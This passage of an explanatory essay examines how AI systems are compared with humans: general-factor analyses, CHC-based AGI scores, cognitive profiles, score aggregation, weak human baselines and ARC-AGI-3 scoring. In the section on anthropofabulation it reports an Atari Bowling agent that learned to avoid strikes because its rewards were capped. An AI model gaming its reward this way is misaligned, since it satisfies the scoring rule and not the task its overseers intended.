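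But the factor doesn't measure how capable the models are. If every model's score on every test fell by half, the correlations and the factor would stay the same. Ilić and Gignac point out that people show a general factor at every level of ability, so they object to using "general intelligence" as a name for human-level performance.

It also does not show that a single mechanism produces the scores. Large cities have more dentists and more bakeries than small ones, but dentistry and baking have little in common. Similarly, a developer with more money can train a larger model on more text, which may improve many unrelated skills. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

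Epoch AI warns that progress over time also raises the correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer tried to remove this effect using 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation before he subtracted the trend over time and 77% afterwards, so progress explains some, but far from all, of the general factor. Krakauer also notes that models are not a natural population like people, because companies build each one to improve on earlier ones, train them on much of the same text and aim for high scores on known benchmarks.

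Krakauer's title refers to signs that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The later group had just four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Newer models also score close to the maximum on several of these tests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

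The negative correlations Krakauer found after removing the general factor from the five-benchmark data are weaker evidence of specialisation than he took them to be. Of the 10 remaining correlations, 7 were negative, and the average was −0.24. But all five tests count almost equally towards the factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, which alone would produce an average of about −0.25. It is more informative to look at which leftover scores tend to rise together. Those for competition maths rise with those for advanced science questions, and those for school arithmetic rise with those for writing code.

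None of these analyses included people. A general factor across models helps rank models against one another, but comparing them with humans requires another method.

### Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities with equal weight

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose ten abilities based on CHC, which one of them, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, helped develop. Each ability is worth ten points, so a score of 100% means AGI.

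| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
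| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores date from 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The scores are uneven, or "jagged" as AI researchers call it, with full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new memories.

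The rise from 27 to 57 comes partly from new kinds of input. GPT-4, as tested, could not handle images or sound. GPT-5 could, which accounts for 12 of the 30 extra points: four for vision, six for hearing, and two for working memory that involves images or several senses. Adding hearing to a system is progress, but of a different kind from learning calculus.

One advantage of starting from CHC is that psychologists defined its abilities before anyone was arguing about AGI scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that a developer therefore can't quietly drop an ability after a bad result. But the paper distinguishes the origin of CHC from the newer choices about how to adapt the tests to machines and how much weight to give each one, which lack the century of research behind CHC.

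Choices about which abilities to count and how to weight them have large effects on the score. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from the CHC list. They did this on purpose, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) does nearly the opposite and gives sensing and movement half of its generality score. Under that rule, a system with perfect reasoning and no ability to sense or move would get at most 50%, while Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct nothing for its inability to move.

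Within on-the-spot reasoning, planning and adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's answers) are worth one point each, so a system could fail at both and still score 98%. The cook needed similar abilities when she found plates where she expected pans.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything the scheme tests. A typical graduate, like many other well-educated adults, would therefore score less, though Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier schemes, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. GPT-5's 57% is a share of the available points and doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% as intelligent as a person.

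### Google DeepMind: a profile measured against people

Burnell and colleagues' framework starts by measuring AI against people. It has ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Generation means producing outputs such as speech, text and movements. Metacognition means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking, such as noticing that one is unsure. Executive functions include planning, holding back impulses and switching between approaches. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the basic ones.

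In the evaluation, researchers first test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults. Finally, they build a cognitive profile, which shows the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system that does better on the attention tasks than 700 people out of 1,000, for example, is at the 70th percentile for attention.

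The framework has no total score, but it describes what certain profiles would mean. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. Because of the positive manifold, the real proportion must be much higher. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be 1 in 11. A machine that passed this test would therefore have a better all-round profile than roughly nine out of ten people, although it might beat only half of all people on any one faculty.

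Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. If nearly everyone correctly names 99 or 100 objects out of 100, a system that names 97 will rank near the bottom. That could be a serious weakness in a self-driving car and a trivial one in a shopping assistant, but the percentile would be the same.

Burnell and colleagues published the framework without a profile of any actual system. Their three examples are hypothetical, and they think existing benchmarks are not good enough to produce a reliable profile. In March 2026 Google started a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests. The contest was for tests of the five faculties, out of ten, where Burnell and colleagues saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April, and Google planned to announce the results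 on 1 June. Someone would still have to give a winning test to a large sample of people before it could contribute to a profile.

### Adding up an uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten scores, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage still gets nine points for its speed, and questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a complete failure of memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

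Other rules for combining scores penalize low scores more. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, which gives low scores even more influence. The strictest rule uses only the lowest score.

| Scores on ten abilities | Mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
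| Nine at 90, one at 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 | 10 |
| Nine at 90, one at 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary mean barely distinguishes these three systems. The geometric mean separates them more clearly, but it is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. Raising the weakest ability's score from 0 to 1 would lift the geometric mean from 0 to 57, so the result could depend on whether a grader gave credit for one lucky answer.

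Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single rule. All the rules in the table belong to one family, the generalised mean:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. M(p) is the ordinary mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The system in the last row of the table would score about 34.

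On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. The 58% is a slightly older figure for GPT-5's total. Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, but the true value is 0, because a single zero score makes the whole mean zero. He avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would have given about 8.

Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of abstract puzzles. Fourati cites these results in support of the measure because they are closer to its 24% than to the ordinary mean of 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a puzzle set depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. Scores on an easier set would have been closer to the ordinary mean.

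Scores under strict rules also depend on how we divide up the abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities and treats long-term storage and retrieval as one, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues split them. GPT-5 got 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval. Merging these into a single ability at 20% raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to about 54, but its ordinary mean only from 57 to 61.

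A harder problem is that deficits that lower a score equally can have very different consequences. Nicholas Saunderson, the blind professor of mathematics at Cambridge, would have got zero for visual processing. H.M., the patient who could hardly form new memories of events, would have got close to zero for much of long-term memory storage. Both men would score at or near zero on the geometric mean or the minimum, and each would lose about ten points on the ordinary mean. Yet Saunderson had a distinguished career, while H.M. depended on carers for the rest of his life.

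Saunderson coped because he could do by touch and hearing much of what other people do by sight, while H.M. had no comparable substitute for remembering what had happened that morning. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where an AI system uses a strength to cover for a weakness, such as searching the web because it can't recall facts reliably. They are right that this can make a system look more general than it is, but people don't consider Saunderson less capable for calculating on a board with pins he could feel. A workaround should be judged mainly by how many tasks it works for, which no formula can determine from ten scores alone.

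Averages hide differences within a single ability too. Suppose two systems each solve half of a set of reasoning problems. One solves all the easy problems and none of the hard ones, while the other solves half of each. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should look at how success changes with difficulty. They call a system more general if it succeeds reliably up to some level of difficulty and then fails, and less general if its successes are scattered. An employer could plan around the first system more easily. But the approach needs an agreed scale of difficulty, and what is hard for people often differs from what is hard for machines.

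For most purposes it seems best to publish the profile of scores and let users apply their own weights. Someone who wants a system to transcribe interviews can ignore its score for mental rotation. If a company insists on a single number, it should at least report the lowest score as well.

### Whether composite faculties test the combination

Burnell and colleagues included two composite faculties to measure how well a system can use several basic ones together. Whether the composites measure this depends on the tasks. The paper defines problem solving as finding effective solutions to problems in particular domains, and cites Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, as an existing benchmark for it. Answering one of these questions takes knowledge and reasoning at the same time, so the exam does combine faculties. But each question supplies the information the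 system needs, and a wrong answer has no effect on the next question. With tasks like these, the problem-solving score is mostly a ninth separate score alongside those for the basic faculties.

Social cognition could be a better test of combined perception, learning and action. To calm an angry customer, a system must notice how she reacts, remember what she has already said and change its approach if an apology makes her angrier. A multiple-choice question about what an angry customer probably feels would also count as a test of social cognition, but it would require much less.

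The composites are most informative when researchers compare them with the basic faculties. If a system scored at the 90th percentile on all eight basic faculties but at the 40th on problem solving, researchers could reasonably suspect that it has trouble combining those faculties. They could not see this from the eight basic scores alone. They would first have to rule out simpler explanations, such as the system not knowing enough chemistry to solve the chemistry problems.

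## Which humans are the standard, and under what conditions

A percentile ranks a machine against the people who took the test, so it depends on who those people were. Suppose a machine correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about tax returns. The table compares that score with invented scores for six human standards.

| Human standard | Score | The machine, at 70, is |
|---|---|---|
| Average of adults chosen at random | 35 | Above human level |
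| Median of 200 paid online workers | 45 | Above human level |
| Median of 20 accountants | 70 | At human level |
| Best of the 20 accountants | 85 | Below human level |
| Median accountant with tax software and a colleague to ask | 92 | Below human level |
| Questions that at least one of the 20 accountants got right | 98 | Below human level |

The right standard depends on the decision. Someone who would otherwise ask a neighbour about her taxes should care about the first row. An accounting firm should care more about accountants with software and colleagues.

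The best individual's score depends on how many people take the test. If accountants' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of 20 will score about 85 and the best of 1,000 about 96. A machine could therefore fall below the "best human" just because the researchers tested more people.

Counting a success by anyone in a group raises the human standard even faster. If ten people each have an independent 20% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one will solve it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). It seems fair to give the machine ten attempts too, although ten runs of one model are probably less varied than ten people.

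These standards can give very different results even for the same people. *H-ARC* (2024) gave 800 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. On average, they solved 76% of the easier half and 64% of the harder half, but 790 of the 800 puzzles were each solved by at least one worker. *H-ARC* suggests that the averages may be less durable than the finding that people can solve the puzzles, because an average describes what workers on one website do for a particular rate of pay.

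### Atari: one games tester and 58 world records

In 2015 researchers at DeepMind described a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the images on the screen. They compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Scores in different games aren't comparable, so they used a human-normalised score:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

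Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, which earns points in some games. A result of 0% means the agent does no better than random play, and 100% means it matches the person.

In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, random play scores 1.5 and the tester scored 30.5. A later agent, Rainbow-IQN, scored 175.47, which gives it a normalised score of (175.47 − 1.5) / (30.5 − 1.5), or 600%. The agent looks superhuman compared with the tester, but its normalised score falls to 20% when the world record of 864 replaces the tester's score.

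Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected human world records for 58 games in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* The agent Rainbow had a median score of about 200% measured against the tester, but only about 4% measured against the records. They call the tester's scores a beginner's baseline and consider claims of superhuman play based on them misleading.

The formula also produces misleading percentages when the person barely beats random play. In Video Pinball, random play scores about 15,700, the tester scored about 17,700, and the record is 89 million, so the formula gives the record more than 4 million percent. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the world records average 99,300% on this scale, but Video Pinball alone accounts for about 85% of that average. The median, 4,400%, is a better guide.

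Scores depended heavily on the test conditions. Researchers had been giving agents help that varied from paper to paper, such as a signal whenever they lost a life, or a list of only the buttons that do something in that game. Rainbow's median fell from 4.2% of the record to 2.6% without this help and with a rule that sometimes repeats the agent's last move so that it can't memorise a perfect sequence. That drop is nearly as large as the whole improvement from the 2015 program to Rainbow, which took several years of research.

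The time limit mattered too. Researchers usually stopped the game after 5 or 30 minutes, whereas the record holders had played for hours. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, Rainbow-IQN beat the record in four games instead of one. In three games it was still scoring after 100 hours. Hardly anyone could play that long without sleep, so these victories partly reflect endurance.

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human baseline on all 57 Atari games then in common use, but this did not establish whether it could match human world records. World records are a good measure of how much room for improvement remains, but they come from many specialists rather than one player. Neither standard shows how well an ordinary person would play after an afternoon's practice. Measuring that would require a larger sample of players.

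### Common faults in human baselines

Human baselines are often weak, and a baseline of one person is an extreme case. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. Romero and colleagues list the main faults: researchers test few people or whoever is convenient, give people and models different questions, and don't report how uncertain the results are.

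A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of average human performance. Suppose eight people average 70 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15. The 95% confidence interval for the wider group's average is about 57 to 83, so a model that scores 78 could be above or below that average. With 200 people, the interval would be about 68 to 72, and the model would be clearly above average.

Giving people and models different questions can be a bigger problem, because a larger sample doesn't fix it. Testing people is expensive, so researchers may give them only 50 questions from a set of 500. If those 50 are easier than the rest, people will score higher than they would on the full set.

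Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which population they want to represent, recruit people accordingly, give people and machines the same questions, and report the uncertainty and how they ran the test. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* also recommends matched questions, as well as enough participants who are new to the task. It suggests asking participants how hard they found the task, which can show whether the same things are hard for people and machines.

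Who the humans were and how they were tested matter a great deal when a comparison supports a claim about safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI companies should report when they test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. If a company uses a human baseline, it should describe who the people were, how it recruited them, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. If it has no baseline, it should explain why and offer some other comparison. The paper mentions reports that place a model "above human average" without defining the level of expertise. That level matters because a model that outperforms the average member of the public at virology is much less worrying than one that outperforms virologists.

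*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the full STREAM standard, which covers much more than human baselines. The companies reported many of the details inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three reports.

### School-leavers or the whole world

Google DeepMind chose adults who have completed upper secondary education, which usually ends at about 18, as its human standard. The sample is meant to be demographically representative of that group, which avoids the common fault of using an unrepresentative sample. Nearly everyone in it should also be able to read the instructions, so a low score is less likely to reflect trouble with reading.

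The choice excludes children and the large share of the world's adults who left school earlier. Excluding them probably raises human scores more on tests of mathematics or written comprehension than on tests of attention or face recognition. The median could therefore be harder for a machine to reach on some faculties than on others, for reasons that have more to do with schooling than with cognition. The sample would also contain few specialists, so even a machine at the 99th percentile might have less knowledge of brain surgery than a neurosurgeon.

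Romero and colleagues want to compare machines with everyone alive. Since nobody can test a random sample of humanity, they estimate the result from existing tests in three steps:

1. A language model rates the demands of each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Written rules define the levels, which run from 0 to 5 and above.
2. Language models receive the question, a description of the people who took the test and the share who answered correctly. They then estimate p, the share of the world population that would answer correctly under similar conditions.
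3. A formula converts p into a level of difficulty, L = −log_B(p), where B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level.

One question from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, gives a formula linking a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace and asks for his walking speed. Its success rate was 19%. Suppose a language model estimates that 8% of the world's population would get it right. With B = 10, the question's level is −log₁₀(0.08), or about 1.1. On this scale, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question.

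The original scales all assumed B = 10, but the estimated values were about 5 for knowledge, 17 for attention and 1.6 for comprehension. By the formula, about 1 person in 130 would answer a level 3 question correctly on the knowledge scale, compared with 1 in 5,000 on the attention scale and 1 in 4 on the comprehension scale. Anyone who compared a machine's levels across these scales without correcting for these differences could badly misjudge its strengths.

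The method is attractive partly because it doesn't make the average human a target. Romero and colleagues compare their reference population to the definition of the metre. The choice of population matters little once the scale is fixed, because researchers can place any group, such as teenagers or nurses, or a new model on it. Romero and colleagues also admit that the world population is an odd standard if taken literally. It includes babies and people with dementia, so a machine could match it more easily than it could match healthy, educated adults.

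### Whether a language model can stand in for the world

The method depends on the second step. To test that step, Romero and colleagues gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. The true rate was known in each case. The table compares the models' estimates with those of a simpler method, which assumes that the overall rate equals the subgroup's.

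| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation with true rates, language models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (short reasoning tests) | 3–4 points | 7 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA (age 15) | 9–11 points | – | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| TIMSS (maths and science, grades 4 and 8) | 12–16 points | 13 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

The language models clearly reduced the error on ICAR, but on TIMSS they did no better than making no adjustment and were worse at ranking the questions by difficulty. The TIMSS comparison is rough because the two calculations covered different sets of countries, but it gives little reason to trust the adjustment on a varied international test.

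The TIMSS errors also varied by country. In one cluster, which included the United States, England and Australia, the estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the true rates. In another, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so the estimates contained almost no information about which questions were hard. Romero and colleagues argue that the method gets predictably worse as cultural distance grows. But they want to estimate the world's population, most of which lives outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best.

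Even these results may be too optimistic. In the validation, the language model estimated the result for a group that included the people it already knew about. Estimating from a few hundred thousand schoolchildren to all of humanity is a much bigger step, and nobody has the true answer to check the estimate against.

The logarithm makes errors most serious for hard questions, which evaluators need to tell strong models apart. With B = 10, levels 1 to 5 correspond to success rates from 10% down to 0.001%, so an average error of 12 percentage points is larger than that entire range. Errors are probably smaller for questions that hardly anyone can answer, but mistaking 1% for 5% would still move a question from level 2 to level 1.3.

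For now, the method seems more useful for roughly comparing tests than for deciding whether a machine has reached human level. Testing a few thousand people in several countries would be slower and more expensive, but it would provide the data needed to check the extrapolation.

### Time, pay, tools and the form of the question

The same group of people can produce very different baselines under different test conditions. The UK Biobank health study gave more than 168,000 adults a 13-question reasoning test with a two-minute limit, or about nine seconds per question. That limit seriously constrains a person but might not constrain a fast language model at all. Without it, people would presumably answer more questions correctly, which would change the gap between them and the model even though their intelligence had not changed.

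How people are paid affects how hard they try. *H-ARC* acknowledges that its averages might have been different if it had paid people more for correct answers only. People who earn the same for a guess as for ten minutes' thought have a good reason to guess. A low human average might then partly reflect a lack of effort, and a machine could beat it without matching people who were trying.

The form of the questions also matters. Romero and colleagues dropped every question that needed a picture so that language models could process the rest as text. This makes the comparison between people and models fairer, but the resulting scales don't measure how well a machine reads a map or a diagram.

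The effect of time is clearest in long tasks. In 2024 Wijk and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems. When experts and AI agents each had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Depending on the time limit it chose, a company could have truthfully reported that AI was far better than experts, slightly worse or much worse.

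The 32 hours were a total over several separate attempts, and Wijk and colleagues counted the best one. The longest budget therefore also changed the human standard, because it compared the agents with the most successful of several experts rather than with one expert who worked for 32 hours.

*PaperBench* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark in which the task is to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, found a similar reversal. OpenAI recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. Its o1 model led at first but improved little after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, but overtook o1 after 24 hours.

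This baseline favoured the people. They worked on papers they were confident they could replicate, could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, and had four weeks to fit the work around other commitments. After the first week, only the best of the three people on each paper continued. The human result was therefore the best of three attempts, while o1's was an average over three runs. This difference may explain some of the human lead, but it doesn't explain why o1 stopped improving so early.

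Agents can now work productively for much longer than o1 could, so neither study shows where people would overtake them today. Both studies show that a single time limit can give a misleading ranking, so it is better to report scores at several limits, as they did.

### Telling a missing ability from a badly suited test

Even a well-run baseline doesn't explain why a machine did worse than people. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system knows, which linguists call "competence", from its performance on a test. A native English speaker who knows the grammar may still get lost in a long sentence with several nested clauses because she can't hold that many words in mind.

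Psychologists who study infants and animals have dealt with this problem for decades. Babies probably drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that objects fall. When researchers show them an object floating without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that could be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to it. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn human language.

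Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between humans and machines fairer, one of which is to give machines human limits. For example, people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while an image-recognition program may receive every part of a photograph in equal detail. Blurring the edges of the program's image would make the two inputs more alike.

Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. Some programs that label images have to choose from a fixed list and can't answer "noise". They might label an image that looks like meaningless noise as an armadillo, which seems absurd to a person. But in 2019, when Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar forced choice, people picked the program's label more often than chance.

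People and machines sometimes need different versions of a task. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but often suddenly fail if the piece gets slightly smaller. Earlier research tested machines on pieces that were just large enough for people and found no such sharp drop in recognition. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, instead used pieces that were just large enough for the machine and found a similar drop.

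The same problem arises with language models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between performance and competence to them, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's incidental demands can hide what a model can do. For example, a model might understand a story but lose marks because it doesn't put its answer in the required format.

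Researchers risk explaining away every failure as a performance problem. To avoid this, they should say which obstacle they suspect, remove it and test the machine again. If it still fails, as Nim did, the excuse is weaker. Competence matters most to people who study how minds work, but performance matters most to people deciding whether to use the machine. A company can't rely on a model that keeps losing its place in a long spreadsheet, even if it could otherwise do the accounts.

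### Comparing machines with people as they are

Researchers can also be unfair to machines by overestimating people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of measuring a machine or an animal against an inflated idea of human ability. Scientists who study animals have long worried about seeing human qualities in animals that aren't there. Buckner thinks they have also learned to watch for the opposite mistake, and that AI researchers have paid it much less attention.

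AI systems are often criticised for exploiting the scoring rule instead of learning the task. In the Atari game Bowling, the agents' training capped every reward at one point, so a strike was worth no more than a single pin, and the agent learned to avoid strikes. This looks foolish compared with an idealised person who understands what bowling is for, but real people do similar things at work. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls, some will hang up on customers with difficult problems.

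Critics also call neural networks black boxes because nobody can fully explain their decisions. Buckner replies that human decisions are opaque too. Most people can't say how they recognise a friend's face, and they may sincerely give the wrong reason for choosing one job candidate over another. He argues that a weakness shared by people and machines can't by itself show that the two are fundamentally different, but he isn't trying to prove that neural networks think as people do.

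People may do worse than expected on a test that looks easy. The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition based on experiments with animals, placed AI agents in a simulated arena where they had to find food behind obstacles. Its tasks looked easy for people, but *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* points out that this was an untested assumption. The controls, the speed of the simulation or the look of the objects might have made the tasks harder than the real experiments. Psychologists have been surprised by apparently simple tasks before. Crows have bent wire into a hook to reach food, which young children seldom think of doing.

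An idealised standard is right for some purposes. A hospital may reasonably want a machine that never confuses two drugs, although nurses and doctors occasionally do. But a machine that falls short of this standard may still match or exceed human performance, because no human meets it either.

### Whether "human" is too vague to be a standard

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" cannot define AGI, because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks, method of combining abilities or limit on resources. He adds that even a fixed group of people would be a poor model of general intelligence. Humans are good at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for, but fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for any computer.

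The first argument is convincing against anyone who calls a machine human-level without specifying a standard, but it doesn't show that researchers can't specify one. People also differ in height, but a clothing company can still measure a sample of its customers and find the median. The differences between people are even useful, since they let researchers report a percentile instead of a pass or fail.

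Majumdar shows how to make such claims precise by measuring generality as a system's average performance over a stated mix of tasks, within a stated budget of computing power, memory, experience, time and tools. Researchers can specify the same things for a human baseline, along with who the people were and how they were recruited.

His second argument matters only if "human-level" is supposed to mean "completely general". A machine can do as well as most adults on a stated range of tasks even if adults aren't good at everything. People who treat "human-level" and "general" as synonyms do sometimes wrongly infer that such a machine can solve any problem.

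Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. If the standard is success on 95% of tasks and a machine achieves exactly 95%, adding even a few tasks that it can't do will push it below the line, though its score will barely change. If a new test replaces 1% of the old tasks, the machine's average can move by at most one percentage point. The same is true of the human average, so a small change can reverse a very close result but not a clear one. After a large change in the tasks, researchers need to test people again.

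In the tax example, a precise claim would be that the machine matches the median score of 20 accountants who answered the same 100 questions alone, in two hours, without software. An accounting firm reading that claim could tell that nobody had compared the machine with accountants who work the way its own staff do.

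## Interactive games as a test of exploring, learning and acting together

*ARC-AGI-3* tests AI agents on small, unfamiliar games. Like the cook in the unfamiliar kitchen, the agents have to find things out as they go, whereas the accountants in the tax example already knew the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet, released the benchmark in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. How that compares with human performance depends a good deal on how the foundation measured people and how much the agent could remember.

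### How a game works

In a game called ls20, the player gets no instructions and sees a maze of coloured squares containing a blue and orange block, a small plus sign, a box with a shape inside it, and a yellow bar. When the player presses an arrow key, the block moves one tile and the bar gets shorter, which suggests that the player controls the block and that the bar shows how many moves are left. Stepping on the plus sign rotates another shape at the edge of the screen. The player eventually works out that this shape has to match the one in the box before the block goes in. Later levels add refuelling points that work only once and a rotation marker that moves around.

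All the games use a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Players know which controls are available, but not what each one does or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones.

The designers assumed only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that one shape can be inside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To rule out luck, they also aimed for levels that random play would win less than once in 10,000 tries. They were more lenient with the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. Random play wins the first level of ls20, for example, about once in 355 tries.

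ARC Prize wants the games to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. In ls20, the player explores by stepping on the plus sign to see what happens, and models the game by concluding that the plus sign rotates the shape. The player then sets a goal by deciding that the two shapes should match, and plans how to reach the box before the moves run out. A player who is bad at any one of these will do badly overall, so the games test these abilities together. But this also means a low score doesn't show which ability was missing, and researchers have to read through the agent's moves to find out.

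### Working out a score

ARC Prize counts only actions in the game, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. For each level the agent completes:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to 115%

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring makes wasted moves expensive, which discourages agents from trying everything. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.)

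Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. The table shows an example for an invented game with six levels.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 115% (144% before the cap) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 25% | 1.25 |
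| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | | | 9.51 |

The weights add up to 21, so the agent scores 9.51 / 21, or 45%. It completed five of the six levels, but it wasted moves on level 5 and didn't finish level 6, which together carry more than half the weight. A second cap limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 15 / 21, or 71%, so an agent can't make up for an unfinished level however well it plays the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

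### What it means that humans solve 100% of the games

ARC Prize tested its games on members of the public in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants across 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released with the public data, reports 458. The finished benchmark has 135 games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

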